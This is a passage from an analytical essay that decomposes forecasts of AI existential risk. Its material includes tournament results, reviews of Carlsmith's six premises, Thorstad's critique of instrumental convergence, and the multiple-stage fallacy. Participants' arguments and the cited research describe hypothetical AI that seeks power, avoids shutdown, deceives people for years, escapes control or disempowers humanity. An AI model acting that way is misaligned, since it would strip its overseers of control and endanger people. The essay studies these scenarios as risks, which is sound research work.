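The superforecasters' 13% for AGI by 2070 is hard to reconcile with their other answers. In the tournament, they gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2050, and a 75% chance that he would by 2100. They also expected "advanced AI" around 2060, meaning a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against a questioner trying to expose it, answer expert questions, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

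The later date explains only part of the difference between 13% and 75%, because 21% by 2050 is already more than 13% by 2070. Bostrom might recognise an AI as AGI before it could replace all human labour, and many respondents may have assumed he would. The groups of respondents also differed, since only about 30 superforecasters answered the Bostrom question.

If Bostrom's verdict is the test, doubt about timelines explains almost none of the superforecasters' low estimate. They gave a 75% chance of that verdict and a 0.225% overall risk, so the conditional risk is at most 0.3% and the timeline share is at most about 5%.

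Some of the growth answers were impossible. The AI experts gave a 15% chance of a year of 15% growth by 2070, but only a 5% chance by 2100. Hadshar lists this among several inconsistencies in the survey. Superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, with 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100. Which of these numbers goes into the calculation changes how much of the gap between the groups comes from timelines:

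| Test for arrival | Superforecasters | AI experts | Part of the gap due to timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% | 19% |
| 15% growth by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% | 56% |
| 15% growth by 2100 (survey) | 3% | 5% | 32% |
| 15% growth by 2100 (tournament) | 2.75% | 25% | 67% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 75% | 87% | 7% |

The rows for growth by 2100 use the conditional risks for growth by 2070, and the remainder in the Bostrom row is assumed to be zero. The experts' 25% and 87% come from only five people. The result for AGI by 2070 is the most reliable of these because it uses the larger survey samples and its own conditional estimates, and covers most of the risk. The growth result could be above or below one half.

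### What participants argued

Each team summarised its members' arguments. Hadshar reports that participants with longer timelines thought current methods would run into limits and that AGI would need a breakthrough whose timing nobody could predict. One team noted that most human behaviour isn't digitised, so there would be no training data for most problems. Others stressed that people had been making over-optimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years. Participants with shorter timelines pointed to language models that had improved faster than expected, and to Gato, a DeepMind system that handled many different kinds of task. One team attributed its disagreement to whether people extrapolated from the past few years or from a longer period.

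On danger, the most common argument against extinction was that killing all but 5,000 people, as the tournament's definition required, would be extremely hard. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara, and that about ten thousand people live in uncontacted tribes that don't depend on the rest of civilisation. Another argued that an AI at war with humanity would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate the world's raccoons. Sceptics also expected people to fight back, regulate AI, and keep it away from nuclear weapons.

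The worried participants replied that an AI wouldn't need to hunt people down, because it might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal corroding, or cool the planet to suit its computers. They said it might also attack first to avoid being shut down. They named engineered pathogens, nuclear war and control of supply chains as possible means, and some thought a single careless developer would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

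The argument about remote populations can explain why the superforecasters' extinction estimate was less than a fifth of their catastrophe estimate, but it can't explain why they put catastrophe at only 2.13%, because an AI could kill a tenth of humanity without reaching those populations. It also doesn't count against a future in which people survive but permanently lose control to AI, which the tournament's questions didn't cover.

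Some of the disagreement was about how powerful AI would become. Expecting AI to stay weak can lower a forecaster's estimate of either arrival or danger, depending on the definition of AGI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote that many of his colleagues suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He guessed that differing views of AI's future power explained about half of the disagreement over whether it would have a big impact this century.

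### How far to trust the numbers

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement cite figures from the full report showing that 42% of experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement with a long-standing concern about AI risk, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. If people worried about AI were more likely to join and to stay, the experts' estimates are higher than those of their fields as a whole. This selection could affect both factors, since people who expect AGI soon also have more reason to spend months discussing it.

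Some participants also complained about the quality of the discussion. One recalled, in comments on the results, people who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how a question is worded. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. An employee of the institute expected the effect to be weaker among tournament participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Any such effect probably distorted the superforecasters' 1% conditional risk more than their 13% for AGI. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of very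 unlikely events.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 short-range questions whose answers are now known. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. One of those results was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

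These errors are a reason to raise both groups' timeline factors, and to raise the superforecasters' by more. That would narrow the gap between their estimates only slightly, because most of the gap comes from the conditional risk. The review found that people who were more accurate on the short-range questions were no more or less worried about the long-run risks, so it doesn't support either group's estimate of the conditional risk over the other's.

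## What do the reviews of Carlsmith's argument show, premise by premise?

Forecasters in the 2022 survey gave the conditional risk as a single number, which doesn't show what they expected to go right if AGI arrived. Joe Carlsmith split that risk into five steps in his 2021 argument about power-seeking AI. He was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was trying to work out how seriously to take the danger. Since then, 33 reviewers have given their own probabilities for most or all of the steps.

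### The six premises

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion (advanced capability). They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives (agentic planning), and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people (strategic awareness). All six premises have a deadline of 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

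1. Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
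5. Disempowerment: the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. Catastrophe: this loss of power is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Carlsmith's six premises multiply to a risk of about 5%. The first is the timeline premise, and the other five multiply to a conditional risk of about 8%. On a log scale, the timeline premise accounts for only 14% of the reduction from certainty to his final estimate. The premises about alignment difficulty and disempowerment, which he gives probabilities of 40% each, each lower the estimate more than twice as much.

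Carlsmith based the 65% on his colleagues' research and on expert opinion. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* doesn't argue for the figure, and he invites readers to substitute their own. He does explain the later numbers. He doubts the incentives mainly because collections of specialised systems might do the same jobs without planning or strategic awareness. On alignment, he thinks developers may be able to train out most power-seeking by selecting against whatever they observe. He expects smaller incidents to give some warning before a trillion-dollar failure, but he also expects careless developers to deploy risky systems and pressure others to follow. He also notes that a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, falls far short of the end of human control.

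All of these numbers are uncertain. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, his overall estimate of the probability of catastrophe ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the premises. Being certain about timelines would have raised his original estimate only to 8%, so he had probably become more worried about the later premises too. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's future. He didn't say by when, so nobody can split that figure into a timeline factor and a conditional risk.

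### Only one low estimate is mainly due to timelines

Open Philanthropy invited twelve of the reviewers, including philosophers and AI safety researchers. The other 21 were superforecasters, ten with expertise in AI and eleven without. Open Philanthropy gave the forecasting company Good Judgment a $231,000 contract to support the superforecasters' reviews. The superforecasters first answered in September 2022, each working alone.

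Twenty-two of the 33 reviewers gave a total clearly below Carlsmith's 5%. Only one of those totals, from the philosopher of physics David Wallace, has a timeline share above one half. The table compares Wallace with three other invited reviewers (Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel and the philosopher David Thorstad) and with the five superforecasters who gave timelines 20% or less.

| | Timeline factor | Total by 2070 | Implied conditional risk | Timeline share |
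|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 5% | 8% | 14% |
| Wallace | 10% | 2% | 20% | 59% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | 2% | 26% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 22% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% | 2% |
| Superforecaster, non-expert 2 | 5% | 0.1% | 2% | 43% |
| Superforecaster, AI expert 6 | 9% | 0.04% | 0.4% | 31% |
| Superforecaster, AI expert 2 | 10% | 0.0% | under 0.5% | under 31% |
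| Superforecaster, non-expert 8 | 15% | "well below 0.5%" | under 3.3% | under 36% |
| Superforecaster, non-expert 7 | 20% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 30% |

Wallace's total is less than half of Carlsmith's, but his risk conditional on APS systems being feasible by 2070 is 20%, two and a half times as high as Carlsmith's. Even that may understate the risk he would see if he were sure they would be feasible. Wallace suspects that people won't work out how to build APS systems without also learning a lot about AI goals, and he doubts that AI will get its goals from anything as crude as training data. These views may be why he gives low probabilities to both timelines and alignment difficulty. If ordinary training did produce APS systems, he would have less reason to give alignment difficulty only 30%. Raising that premise to 100% would put his conditional risk at 57%.

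If the first premise, about timelines, were certain, 20 of the 22 low estimates would still be below 5%. The exceptions are Wallace's and that of another philosopher, Christian Tarsney, whose 3.5% would become 6.4%. Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel both object that Carlsmith's timelines are too short, but certainty about timelines would raise their estimates to only 2% and 1.3%. None of the five superforecasters' estimates would rise above 3.3%. Non-expert 2's case is the closest to Wallace's, but their conditional risk is about 2%, and it would have to be above 5% for their estimate to pass 5% too.

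Some of the answers are missing or inconsistent. AI expert 4's six probabilities multiply to 0.007%, but the stated total is 5%. AI expert 9's multiply to 0.4%, but the stated total is 15%. Non-expert 10 gave a total of "20% or around 0%". Non-expert 8 skipped alignment difficulty and gave only rough limits for several other answers. Wallace and an anonymous reviewer each left out one premise. AI expert 2's total of 0.0% may be rounded, so the table allows for anything up to 0.05%.

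The count of 22 estimates below 5% uses stated totals and leaves out non-expert 10. If we instead multiply the probabilities given for the premises, and treat missing premises as certain, the count rises to 26. Wallace's is still the only one of these estimates with a timeline share above one half, at 57%.

The count is slightly more sensitive to what the timeline factor includes. Carlsmith's first premise covers only whether APS systems will be feasible. A reader might reasonably treat doubt about the second premise, which concerns incentives to build them, as doubt about arrival too. If the timeline factor includes both premises, non-expert 2's share rises to 53%, and two of the 22 low estimates are mainly due to timelines.

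Two invited reviewers with very high estimates, Nate Soares (above 77%) and Daniel Kokotajlo (65%), also have timeline shares above one half. They are so confident about the later premises that most of their remaining doubt is about timing. Kokotajlo's six premises multiply to only 44%, and both reviewers worry that splitting an estimate into many steps makes it too low.

### Where the other reviewers expect things to go right

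Disempowerment is the least likely premise, or tied for least likely, in ten of the 22 low estimates. The same is true of high-impact failures in six. Alignment difficulty is the least likely premise for Garfinkel, Thorstad and one superforecaster. The timelines premise is lowest only for Wallace and non-expert 2, and it ties with disempowerment for non-expert 7.

The superforecasters' median for alignment difficulty in September 2022 was 50%, higher than Carlsmith's 40%. But their medians were lower than his for high-impact failures (30% compared with 65%) and disempowerment (13.5% compared with 40%). AI expert 8 is an extreme example of this pattern. This forecaster was certain that, given the earlier premises, aligned systems would be much harder to build than attractive but misaligned ones, and still put the chance of a trillion-dollar failure at 1 in 100,000.

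One anonymous reviewer, a software engineer on an AI research team, gave the timelines premise 90% and alignment difficulty 80%, but high-impact failures only 10%. The engineer expected smaller incidents to warn people in time, and thought that making AI more capable might itself require better control over its decisions. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* contains evidence both for and against expecting people to respond in time. People have held back from human cloning, and accidents led countries such as the US to cut their use of nuclear power. But scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and were approaching a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, and the problem is still getting worse. The engineer objected to the climate comparison, arguing that far fewer actors will be able to build APS systems than can emit greenhouse gases.

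Aschenbrenner (2021) makes the fullest case against disempowerment in *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He disagrees with Carlsmith mainly about whether people could correct a failure and whether an uncorrected one would be catastrophic. He sees society as a collection of badly behaved agents that keep one another in check. China and Amazon, for example, are powerful and don't share all of humanity's goals, but competition and institutions constrain them. He expects the same to happen with misaligned AI, because many other advanced systems will already exist, and some will defend computer networks while others help people solve alignment after an early scare. Governments could also block chip shipments or bomb data centres.

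Aschenbrenner thinks AI could win anyway only if one system pulled far ahead of the rest very suddenly, or if many systems deceived people in the same way for years. He finds the long deception implausible, partly because rival militaries would all have to hand control to similar systems. He also gives only a 50% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, since the AI's values might be only slightly wrong, or even better than ours.

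In replies published alongside the review, Carlsmith accepts that many AI systems may compete with one another. But he points out that chimpanzees are powerless compared with humans as a whole, even though no single human rules the world. In his view, competition protects people only if they can keep up with the misaligned systems using tools they can control. He also thinks a shared failure is easy to explain without a conspiracy among the systems, because if nobody knows how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. He adds that an escaped AI might not need a large share of the world's chips, since running a finished system takes far less computing power than training it.

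The chimpanzee comparison rebuts the claim that competition between AIs is enough to protect humans, but it doesn't show how long people could stay competitive using weaker AI and their existing control of armies and factories. Carlsmith thinks this would work only temporarily at best, while Aschenbrenner expects it to work long enough for people to solve alignment. Neither position depends on whether APS systems arrive in 2030 or 2069, although a later date might give people more time to prepare.

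Aschenbrenner's timelines have since become much shorter. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series projects that AI will be able to do any remote job by about 2027. If he had kept the conditional risk from his 2021 review, the shorter timelines would have raised his total risk estimate from 0.5% to about 2%.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah also worked through the premises, in the Alignment Newsletter, before looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He got 3%, and later thought 4% was closer. He attributes most of his difference from Carlsmith to being more optimistic about possible remedies. For doubt about timelines to be the main reason for his 4%, he would have to give the timelines premise a probability below 20%. Carlsmith gave it 65%, so timelines would surely then have been their main disagreement.

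### The superforecasters' answers in May 2023

After the individual reviews, Good Judgment put the questions on a platform where superforecasters could challenge one another and revise their answers. Others also took part, and the final figures are the medians of all participants' last forecasts in May 2023.

| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
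| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Total by 2070 | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

By May 2023, the superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith about each of the first three premises and much less confident about the rest. Their total implies a conditional risk of 1.25% and a timeline share of 5%. Carlsmith's original total is five times theirs, but timelines contribute −13% of that gap because the superforecasters gave the timeline premise a higher probability than he did. With his 65% for that premise, their total would have fallen to about 0.8%. Their medians for the six premises multiply to only 0.2%, which would make the conditional risk even lower.

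In answer to separate questions about AGI, the superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%. Assuming it exists by then, they gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, with a timeline share of 25%.

An 80% chance of APS systems by 2070 and a 40% chance of AGI by then are compatible, because an APS system has to excel at only some important tasks, not nearly all of them. If every AGI would also be an APS system, the superforecasters expected half of the futures with APS systems by 2070 to lack AGI. Carlsmith agrees that both figures can be right, but he isn't sure the definitions differ enough to justify such a large gap.

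The risk figures can also be reconciled. If the whole 1% risk by 2070 comes from futures with AGI, which have a 40% chance, the risk within those futures is 2.5%. The other 3.5 points of the 6% must then come from catastrophes between 2070 and 2200, or from kinds of lost control that don't fit Carlsmith's premises. The later deadline could easily account for much of the difference, since superforecasters in the 2022 survey also expected most of the post-AGI extinction risk to fall in the 22nd century.

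But these are medians, so perhaps few individuals held this combination of views, and the superforecasters may have been inconsistent. Either way, doubt about timelines accounts for less than half of the low total. It accounts for a larger share for AGI, because AGI is harder to build.

Carlsmith said the project made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view, but he didn't move far toward the superforecasters. The written arguments hadn't changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far to trust the raw numbers on long-range questions. He had already taken into account that many thoughtful people see less risk than he does. He conceded that good forecasters' main advantage may be how they weigh familiar considerations, which written arguments don't always show.

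He was especially reluctant to defer on the last premise, which the superforecasters put at 40% and he put at 95%. Whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe is largely a question of ethics, and skill at predicting events may not help much in answering it. Multiplying the probabilities of only the first five premises changes the size of some estimates, but Wallace's is still the only low one that is mainly due to doubt about timelines.

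### Thorstad's case against power-seeking

Thorstad gave APS systems a 75% chance of being feasible by 2070, higher than Carlsmith's figure, but still reached the lowest overall estimate of any invited reviewer. He gave the premises on incentives, alignment difficulty and disempowerment 20%, 0.1% and 0.5% respectively. His review asked for a stronger argument that AI would seek power at all, and he has since developed this objection at length. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he notes that critics could dispute whether APS systems will be possible by 2070, but he deliberately makes a different objection.

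His target is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will all seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad separates three claims that he thinks people often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

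Carlsmith's argument depends on the last claim, which the others don't establish. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI might likewise want some power without being willing to disempower humanity to get more.

Thorstad agrees with the usual reply that training can give AI the wrong goals, but argues that the known examples fall far short of the misalignment needed for catastrophe and mostly involve very simple systems. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to value collecting keys, and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is also misaligned, but it is no threat. Catastrophe requires an AI that cares far too little about whether it disempowers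 people, or that values something else enough to disempower them anyway.

Thorstad also expects more capable AI to understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer is good evidence that the model understood the instruction, but weaker evidence about what a powerful AI would do because, as Thorstad points out, an AI that wanted to disempower humanity would have no reason to reveal its plans.

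Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI will tend to seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They shuffle the values an agent assigns to different outcomes among those outcomes, and find that under most shuffles the agent prefers to keep its options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that this doesn't establish how likely training is to produce each set of values. It isn't just luck that decent people help an old woman across the street, even though most ways of shuffling a decent person's values would favour some crime over helping her.

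He also describes a variation in which the off switch leads to a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Counting options in the same way would imply that most agents prefer to go there. If they would, people could make AI safe by offering it many such states. If they wouldn't, because a sensible agent would see that the states are much alike, then the number of options is a poor guide to what an agent wants.

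These objections show that two of Carlsmith's premises, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, need better support than some of their defenders have given them. They don't by themselves justify a probability as low as the 0.1% Thorstad assigns to alignment difficulty, since a claim can be fairly likely even if no one has proved it. But Thorstad's total is also low because of his other estimates. If he used Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty, his total would still be only about 0.009%. If he also used Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment, it would be 0.7%, and certainty about timelines would then raise it to 0.9%.

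## Does breaking an estimate into steps make it too low?

Some of Carlsmith's reviewers suspect that his six-premise format pushes estimates down. If they are right, the conditional risks that reviewers calculated from five separate premises are too low, and so are the corresponding timeline shares. The same flaw in a many-step argument about when AI will arrive would make the timeline factor too low and the timeline share too high.

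### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name "multiple-stage fallacy" in a post about Donald Trump's first presidential campaign. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By the time of Yudkowsky's post, Trump had passed four of them. Two more stages at 50% each would give him a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky accepts that a low estimate may have been reasonable in 2015, but he objects to the 50% for each late stage, because a Trump who had already passed four stages would be a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind.

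He describes three mistakes that people make when they multiply stages:

- They don't condition fully on the earlier stages. It is hard to imagine how much a surprise would change your mind until it happens.
- They avoid probabilities near one, which sound overconfident. The markets' 74% required something like 90% for one stage and 80% for the other.
- They leave out other routes to the same outcome.

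Small errors add up quickly:

| Probability given to each step | Two steps | Six steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 64% | 26% | 11% |
| 90% | 81% | 53% | 35% |
| 95% | 90% | 74% | 60% |

A forecaster who gives each of six steps an 80% chance ends up with a 26% chance that they all happen. If the right figure for each step was 90%, each answer was only a ninth too low, but the total is about half of what it should be. With ten steps, the total would be less than a third of what it should be. Errors in the other direction also compound. If the right figure for each of the six steps was 70%, the total is more than twice what it should be.

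Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's breakdown of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied that he had conditioned each step on the earlier ones and left out other routes because one was far likelier than the rest. He also wanted to see more examples of people using the method before anyone called it a fallacy. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters, recalled that its top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically correct, and one surprising election can't show that people who do it usually produce estimates that are too low.

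### Objections to Carlsmith's six premises

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that people who try to look reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%, which yields 1.6% with six steps and 12.5% with three. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* includes a three-premise version alongside its main argument. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between 1.6% and 12.5%, and Soares worries that the format produced it. Soares's own estimate falls from 77% with three steps to 69% with six.

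Carlsmith had also restated his argument positively, as a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. Soares replies that this doesn't help, because in that version humanity survives if any one of several things goes right. He offers a version in which three things must all go right: people get at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and AI researchers take it seriously and handle it competently. Someone who gives these 50%, 75% and 60% would give humanity a 22.5% chance of surviving until 2070. Soares uses these numbers, which aren't his own estimates, to show that a person with moderate views can end up very worried or hardly worried at all, depending on which outcome needs every step.

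Carlsmith replies that some conclusions do require several separate things to happen, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He thinks the AI argument requires at least two, because AI has to arrive (the timeline factor) and everyone has to die as a result (the conditional risk). He also points out that people might survive even if not all three conditions for survival are met. If they had a 40% chance of surviving when at least one condition failed, their overall chance would be 53.5%, not 22.5%.

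He concedes some of the criticism. He was considering a higher probability for disempowerment, because an AI failure that does a trillion dollars of damage may be more likely to end in complete loss of control than he had assumed. He also agrees that common causes, such as very fast AI progress or incompetent governments, could make several premises true together. But he sees little connection between how hard alignment is and when AI arrives. He also doubts that the routes to catastrophe his premises leave out account for anywhere near half of the total risk, so he thinks including them would less than double his estimate.

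Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the argument, has a different complaint about its structure. Carlsmith asks how likely a catastrophe is, but he could instead ask what it would take to reach safety. Lifland compares this to a board game, in which good players aim for a position they can probably win from. For humanity, that would mean reaching a point where nobody is going to deploy an AI that takes over. Readers thinking about catastrophe tend to picture one AI and ask whether it would escape control, whereas thinking about safety requires them to consider every developer. If twenty developers each had an independent 10% chance of deploying an AI that takes over, the chance that at least one would do so is 88%. Lifland thinks readers rarely give probabilities that high, even when the number of developers justifies them.

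Carlsmith answered that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in misuse, mediocre outcomes and disasters unrelated to AI. He agreed that he could have put more emphasis on the need to stop every developer from deploying such a system. Lifland then suggested asking only which situations would be stable enough to prevent an obvious catastrophe, which largely answers Carlsmith's objection. But the number of developers matters less if their risks aren't independent. Developers may use the same safety methods, answer to the same regulators and learn from the first near miss. If they all succeeded or failed together, the 88% would fall back to 10%.

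Lifland's own probabilities for the premises multiply to 30%, six times Carlsmith's 5%. Both give the timeline premise 65%, so the whole difference comes from the later premises. Using Lifland's numbers raises the timeline share from 14% to 36%, still less than half. For timelines to be the main factor in Carlsmith's estimate, his risk conditional on the timeline premise would have to be above 65%, about eight times what he gave.

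An estimate based on a list of ways to survive also depends on how many the list includes. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, uses the four survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues: a technical plateau, a ban on research, alignment and oversight. If each has an even chance of failing, the risk of doom is 6.25%. Grossi then argues that aligned AI would be one of the best tools for overseeing AI, so oversight is more likely to fail if alignment fails. He also treats a ban as a form of oversight that has already failed, and so raises the chance that oversight fails from 50% to 83%, and the risk of doom to 10.4%. But if there are four more survival stories that nobody has thought of, each with an even chance of failing, the original 6.25% falls to 0.39%. He concludes that nobody can sensibly put a number on the missing stories, so any estimate of doom depends on an assumption about them.

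### Comparing the steps with a direct answer

One way to test for the fallacy is to ask people for their total directly and compare it with the product of their steps. In May 2023, the superforecasters' median direct answer was 1%, about five times the 0.2% they implied by their median answers to Carlsmith's six premises, as Soares would predict. But in September 2022, their median direct answer was 0.3%, only a third of the 0.9% product. The number of steps was the same both times, so it can't explain why the gap reversed. Some of the mismatch probably comes from multiplying medians.

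Individual answers are better evidence. Two superforecasters gave totals far higher than the product of the probabilities they assigned to the premises. They may have been thinking of routes to catastrophe outside the premises, or they may not have believed the product, so the mismatch doesn't show which number is wrong.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by a health economist, reports a survey that covers only the conditional risk. Forty-two people from online communities interested in AI risk were asked to assume that someone had invented AGI. They answered six questions similar to Carlsmith's and also estimated the overall risk directly. Their average answers to the six questions multiply to 18.7%, while their average direct estimate was 23.2%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. Multiplying steps therefore gave a result about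 a fifth to a quarter lower than asking directly, though the comparison is rough because it multiplies averages. Correcting Carlsmith's 8% conditional risk by a similar amount would raise it to about 10%, and his timeline share to 16%.

Splitting an estimate into only a timeline factor and a conditional risk creates fewer opportunities for these mistakes. The forecaster has to get only one conditional probability right instead of five, and two answers of 80% still multiply to 64%. The remainder term also accounts for other routes to catastrophe.

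People can still fail to condition fully. Ruth, who gives transformative AI a 2% chance, has to judge how dangerous AI would be in a world where she was badly wrong about it. Like Silver in 2015, she may change her mind less when she imagines that world than she would if it came about. Owen already expects transformative AI, so he has little to imagine. This mistake is therefore most likely among people whose estimates are low because of doubt about timelines.

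### Ten steps to transformative AI by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, make the clearest many-step argument about the timeline factor alone. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders at OpenAI. Sanders had also won money in the 2022 existential risk tournament. They wrote the essay for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. By transformative AGI they mean AI that can do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less, already deployed at scale. Each probability assumes the steps above it:

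| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour for one person's work | 16% |
| People invent cheap, capable robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
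| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The hardest step is making AGI cheap enough to run. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that computer hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, and they expect it to improve by at most about a hundredfold within 15 years. To be affordable by then, AGI would have to run on far less computation than they think a brain performs, which they consider possible but unlikely.

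They know that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer, and they respond to two common criticisms. First, they say their steps are generic enough to cover many routes to AGI, although they assume it will run on semiconductor chips. Second, they say they conditioned each probability on the earlier steps succeeding. In a world on track for AGI, they expect faster construction of chip factories and power plants, but also a higher risk of war and regulation, because other countries and frightened workers would react.

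Some of the steps may still be more closely linked than their probabilities reflect. Algorithms that learn very efficiently may also be cheap to run, and AI that is cheap to run probably needs fewer chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that manufacturing would be easy if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers, and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. If we double the cost step to 32% and raise the production step to 80%, the total rises to 1.4%. Removing all five kinds of derailment from their original list instead gives 1.1%. Both totals are far below the judges' 10%.

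Raising every step, however, makes a large difference. Their ten probabilities have a geometric average of 58%, so ten steps at 58% would give the same 0.4%. Ten steps at 79% would give 10%, and ten at 92% would give about 45%. They say that going above 10% seems to require unreasonably high probabilities, but Yudkowsky warns about this judgement. Probabilities of 80% or 90% for many steps in a row can look overconfident even when they are right.

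AI progress up to late 2026 bears most directly on the first two steps. The gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the 2022 forecasters thought unlikely, is evidence about algorithms but not about robots or chip factories. If the first two steps became certain and nothing else changed, the estimate would rise from 0.4% to 1.7%. If AGI also became cheap enough to run, the estimate would rise to about 10%. The real increase should be larger, because completing the first two steps in the 2020s rather than in 2042 would leave many more years for the others.

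Wars, pandemics and depressions had not derailed AI by late 2026, but this is weak evidence about the years to 2043. If the danger is spread evenly over twenty years, getting through three of those years raises the overall estimate by less than a tenth. Faster technical progress could also lead to new restrictions on AI, which would lower the probability for the regulation step even as the progress raised the probabilities for other steps.

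The 0.4% is also a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe by 2043, because the bar for transformative AGI is so high. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that an AI that killed everyone with a virus or tiny robots would only have to do it once, so it wouldn't need to be cheap or good at ordinary jobs. They set such scenarios aside because they took the contest to be about AI that does economic work in bulk. Suppose a forecaster accepts their 0.4% but also sees a 20% chance of superhuman AI by 2043 that is too expensive to count as transformative, with a 5% risk of catastrophe if it arrives. That adds one percentage point to the forecaster's estimate of catastrophe, which is more than the 0.4% chance of transformative AGI.

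### Uncertainty about each step

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gets a much lower estimate from the same survey of 42 people. It uses a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord developed to study why we see no signs of alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each of the six questions, then multiplies the six answers to make an artificial forecast. It repeats this process 5,000 times.

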